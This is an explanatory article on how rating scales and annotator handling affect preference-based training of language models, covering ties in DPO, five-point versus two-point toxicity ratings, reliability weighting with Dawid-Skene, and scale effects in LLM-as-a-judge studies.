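Ties looked more useful in human votes from a chatbot comparison site. When 17 percent of the training pairs were ties, TODO's accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 76.8 to 78.5 percent, while DPO's fell from 77.5 to 76.3 percent.

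### Five points against two

Kagrecha and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which finer feedback helped a system learn what people wanted, for instance by letting it ask fewer questions. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested several scales on language models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026).

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot replies to prompts related to gender. Participants rated toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, with about three people rating each reply. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' outputs. In a check, its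 scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85 percent of the time.

| Version of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five points, every rating | 0.242 |
| Three points, every rating | 0.225 |
| Two points, neutral ratings removed | 0.198 |
| Five points, average per reply | 0.229 |
| Five points, majority vote | 0.158 |
| Five points, first annotator only | 0.146 |
| Five points, unanimous replies only | 0.039 |

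The five-point version reduced toxicity 22 percent more than the two-point version. But the researchers created the two-point and three-point versions by merging levels of the same five-point answers, as Kagrecha and colleagues did with their 11-point scale. The experiment therefore shows the loss from discarding detail after collecting it, not how people would have answered on a shorter scale. The two-point version also had fewer ratings because it left out the neutral ones.

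Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than using the majority vote did. Some of that gain may come from having more data, because there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 replies that a majority vote could label. The unanimous dataset was even smaller, because annotators disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the replies.

Averaging also produces one label per reply, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that majority vote did worse mainly because it discards how far apart the ratings are. If three people rate a reply's toxicity 2, 2 and 5, the majority label is 2, while the average is 3, which reflects the strong objection.

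Lower toxicity also does not show that a model represents its annotators better. Women rated the replies as more toxic than men did, and models trained on women's ratings produced output that was less toxic by 0.035. That is not much smaller than the 0.044 difference between five-point and two-point scales. A method could reduce toxicity by giving more influence to the people who object most, whether or not that reflects the population.

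### Weighting annotators by reliability

Instead of keeping every answer, developers can try to work out whose answers to trust. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, build the Dawid-Skene model into preference training:

1. They reduce each answer to a preference for one reply, a preference for the other, or a tie.
2. They run the Dawid-Skene algorithm on these three options and discard comparisons whose most likely true answer is a tie.
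3. They average the diagonal of each annotator's confusion matrix to get a reliability score, and use these scores to weight the votes for each reply.
4. They give the comparison a training weight of ½(tanh(1 − H) + 1), where H is the entropy of the weighted vote in bits. H is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split.

If all annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51, so split votes still influence training, but less than unanimous ones.

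They tested the method on two data sets, with two base models and three training methods. The win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose in 10 of the 12 combinations. The largest gain, from 6.1 to 26.1 percent, still left the model below the 36.9 percent it scored before training. The table shows where the gain came from in a more typical case, a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators.

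| Version | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 43.7% |
| Comparisons with the least confident answers removed | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights without reliability estimates | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates without agreement weights | 45.4% |
| Full method | 46.6% |

Removing annotators' least confident answers, without estimating anyone's reliability, produced about half of the gain. The full method also removed many comparisons, because it classified 29 percent as ties, compared with 12 percent under equal weighting.

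The reliability scores are also uncertain. Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest scores mainly to annotators who had labelled very few comparisons. The second data set had no annotator identifiers, so the researchers treated each position in the list of answers as a separate annotator. Each score there may therefore combine several people's answers, although the method still improved most results on that data set.

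A bigger problem is that the model assumes one true preference for each comparison. Suppose half of the comparisons concern facts, on which everyone is right 90 percent of the time. The other half concern style, where 70 percent of annotators always prefer short replies and 30 percent always prefer long ones. If the algorithm treats the majority's taste as the truth, it will estimate the majority's accuracy at 95 percent and the minority's at 45 percent.

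Under the symmetric-error model, the minority's votes would then have a slightly negative weight even on questions of fact, where the minority is as accurate as everyone else. With the estimated accuracies as reliability scores, step 3 would turn the 70 percent majority on style into an 83 percent majority. The comparison would look less contested than it is and would influence training more.

Huang and colleagues say that the estimated preference is not meant to impose a single correct answer. But their benchmarks measure overall win rates, which cannot show whether a model serves people with minority tastes worse than others. Asking some annotators the same questions again would help distinguish carelessness from a consistent minority view. Developers could also estimate annotators' reliability using only comparisons that have a factual answer.

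### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of this rating work, and their scores also depend on the scale. Three studies tested this in different ways. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) compared each model's scores on different scales. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared models' scores with those of people who had all used a scale from 1 to 7. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people and models used the same three scales.

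| Study | Models | Scales | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 5 | 16, with ranges of 3 to 21 points | 11,700 texts |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 10 | 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, 0 to 100 | 1,022 sentences |
| Li and colleagues | 6 | 0 to 5, 0 to 10, 0 to 100 | 150 items, also rated by 12 people |

Jo and colleagues found that changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the range on average. When they divided the range into three equal categories, about 20 percent of texts changed category. Rounding causes some of these changes, because a model that would place a text 30 percent of the way along a continuous scale has to choose 0, 50 or 100 percent on a three-point scale. Random variation between runs may also contribute.

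Toxicity scores changed most, especially between scales with and without negative numbers. On a scale from −5 to 5, the models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic", although it is the middle of the scale. Converting such a score to a range from 0 to 1 gives 0.5, so a harmless comment looks moderately toxic. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same problem on the scale from −3 to 3, where models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the scale shifted one model's average toxicity score by as much as 0.93 points.

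The two studies tested different kinds of detailed instructions, which may explain why their results differ. Jo and colleagues listed aspects of toxicity to consider and found that this made almost no difference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that detailed instructions reduced the problem with negative numbers; their longest prompts explained what the values on the scale meant and gave scored examples. If the models understand toxicity but misread the scale, explaining the numbers addresses the problem more directly.

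The evidence on finer scales is also mixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found slightly smaller errors with scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than with the two seven-point scales. Li and colleagues found that models and people agreed most closely on the scale from 0 to 5 (coefficient 0.85), followed by 0 to 100 (0.84) and 0 to 10 (0.81). But they allowed fractions on every scale, so 0 to 5 was not necessarily coarser than the others.

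The weaker result for the 0 to 10 scale may also be due to the human raters, who agreed with one another least on that scale, while the models agreed with one another most on it. The best scale varied by task, and for open-ended chatbot replies it was 0 to 10.

If a developer uses one scale throughout, a shift that affects all scores equally cancels out when the developer compares two replies. The shift matters when the developer combines scores from different scales or removes replies above a fixed toxicity score. The scale also affects which pairs count as ties. Scores of 7.2 and 7.4 show a preference, but they become a tie if the model has to use whole numbers.
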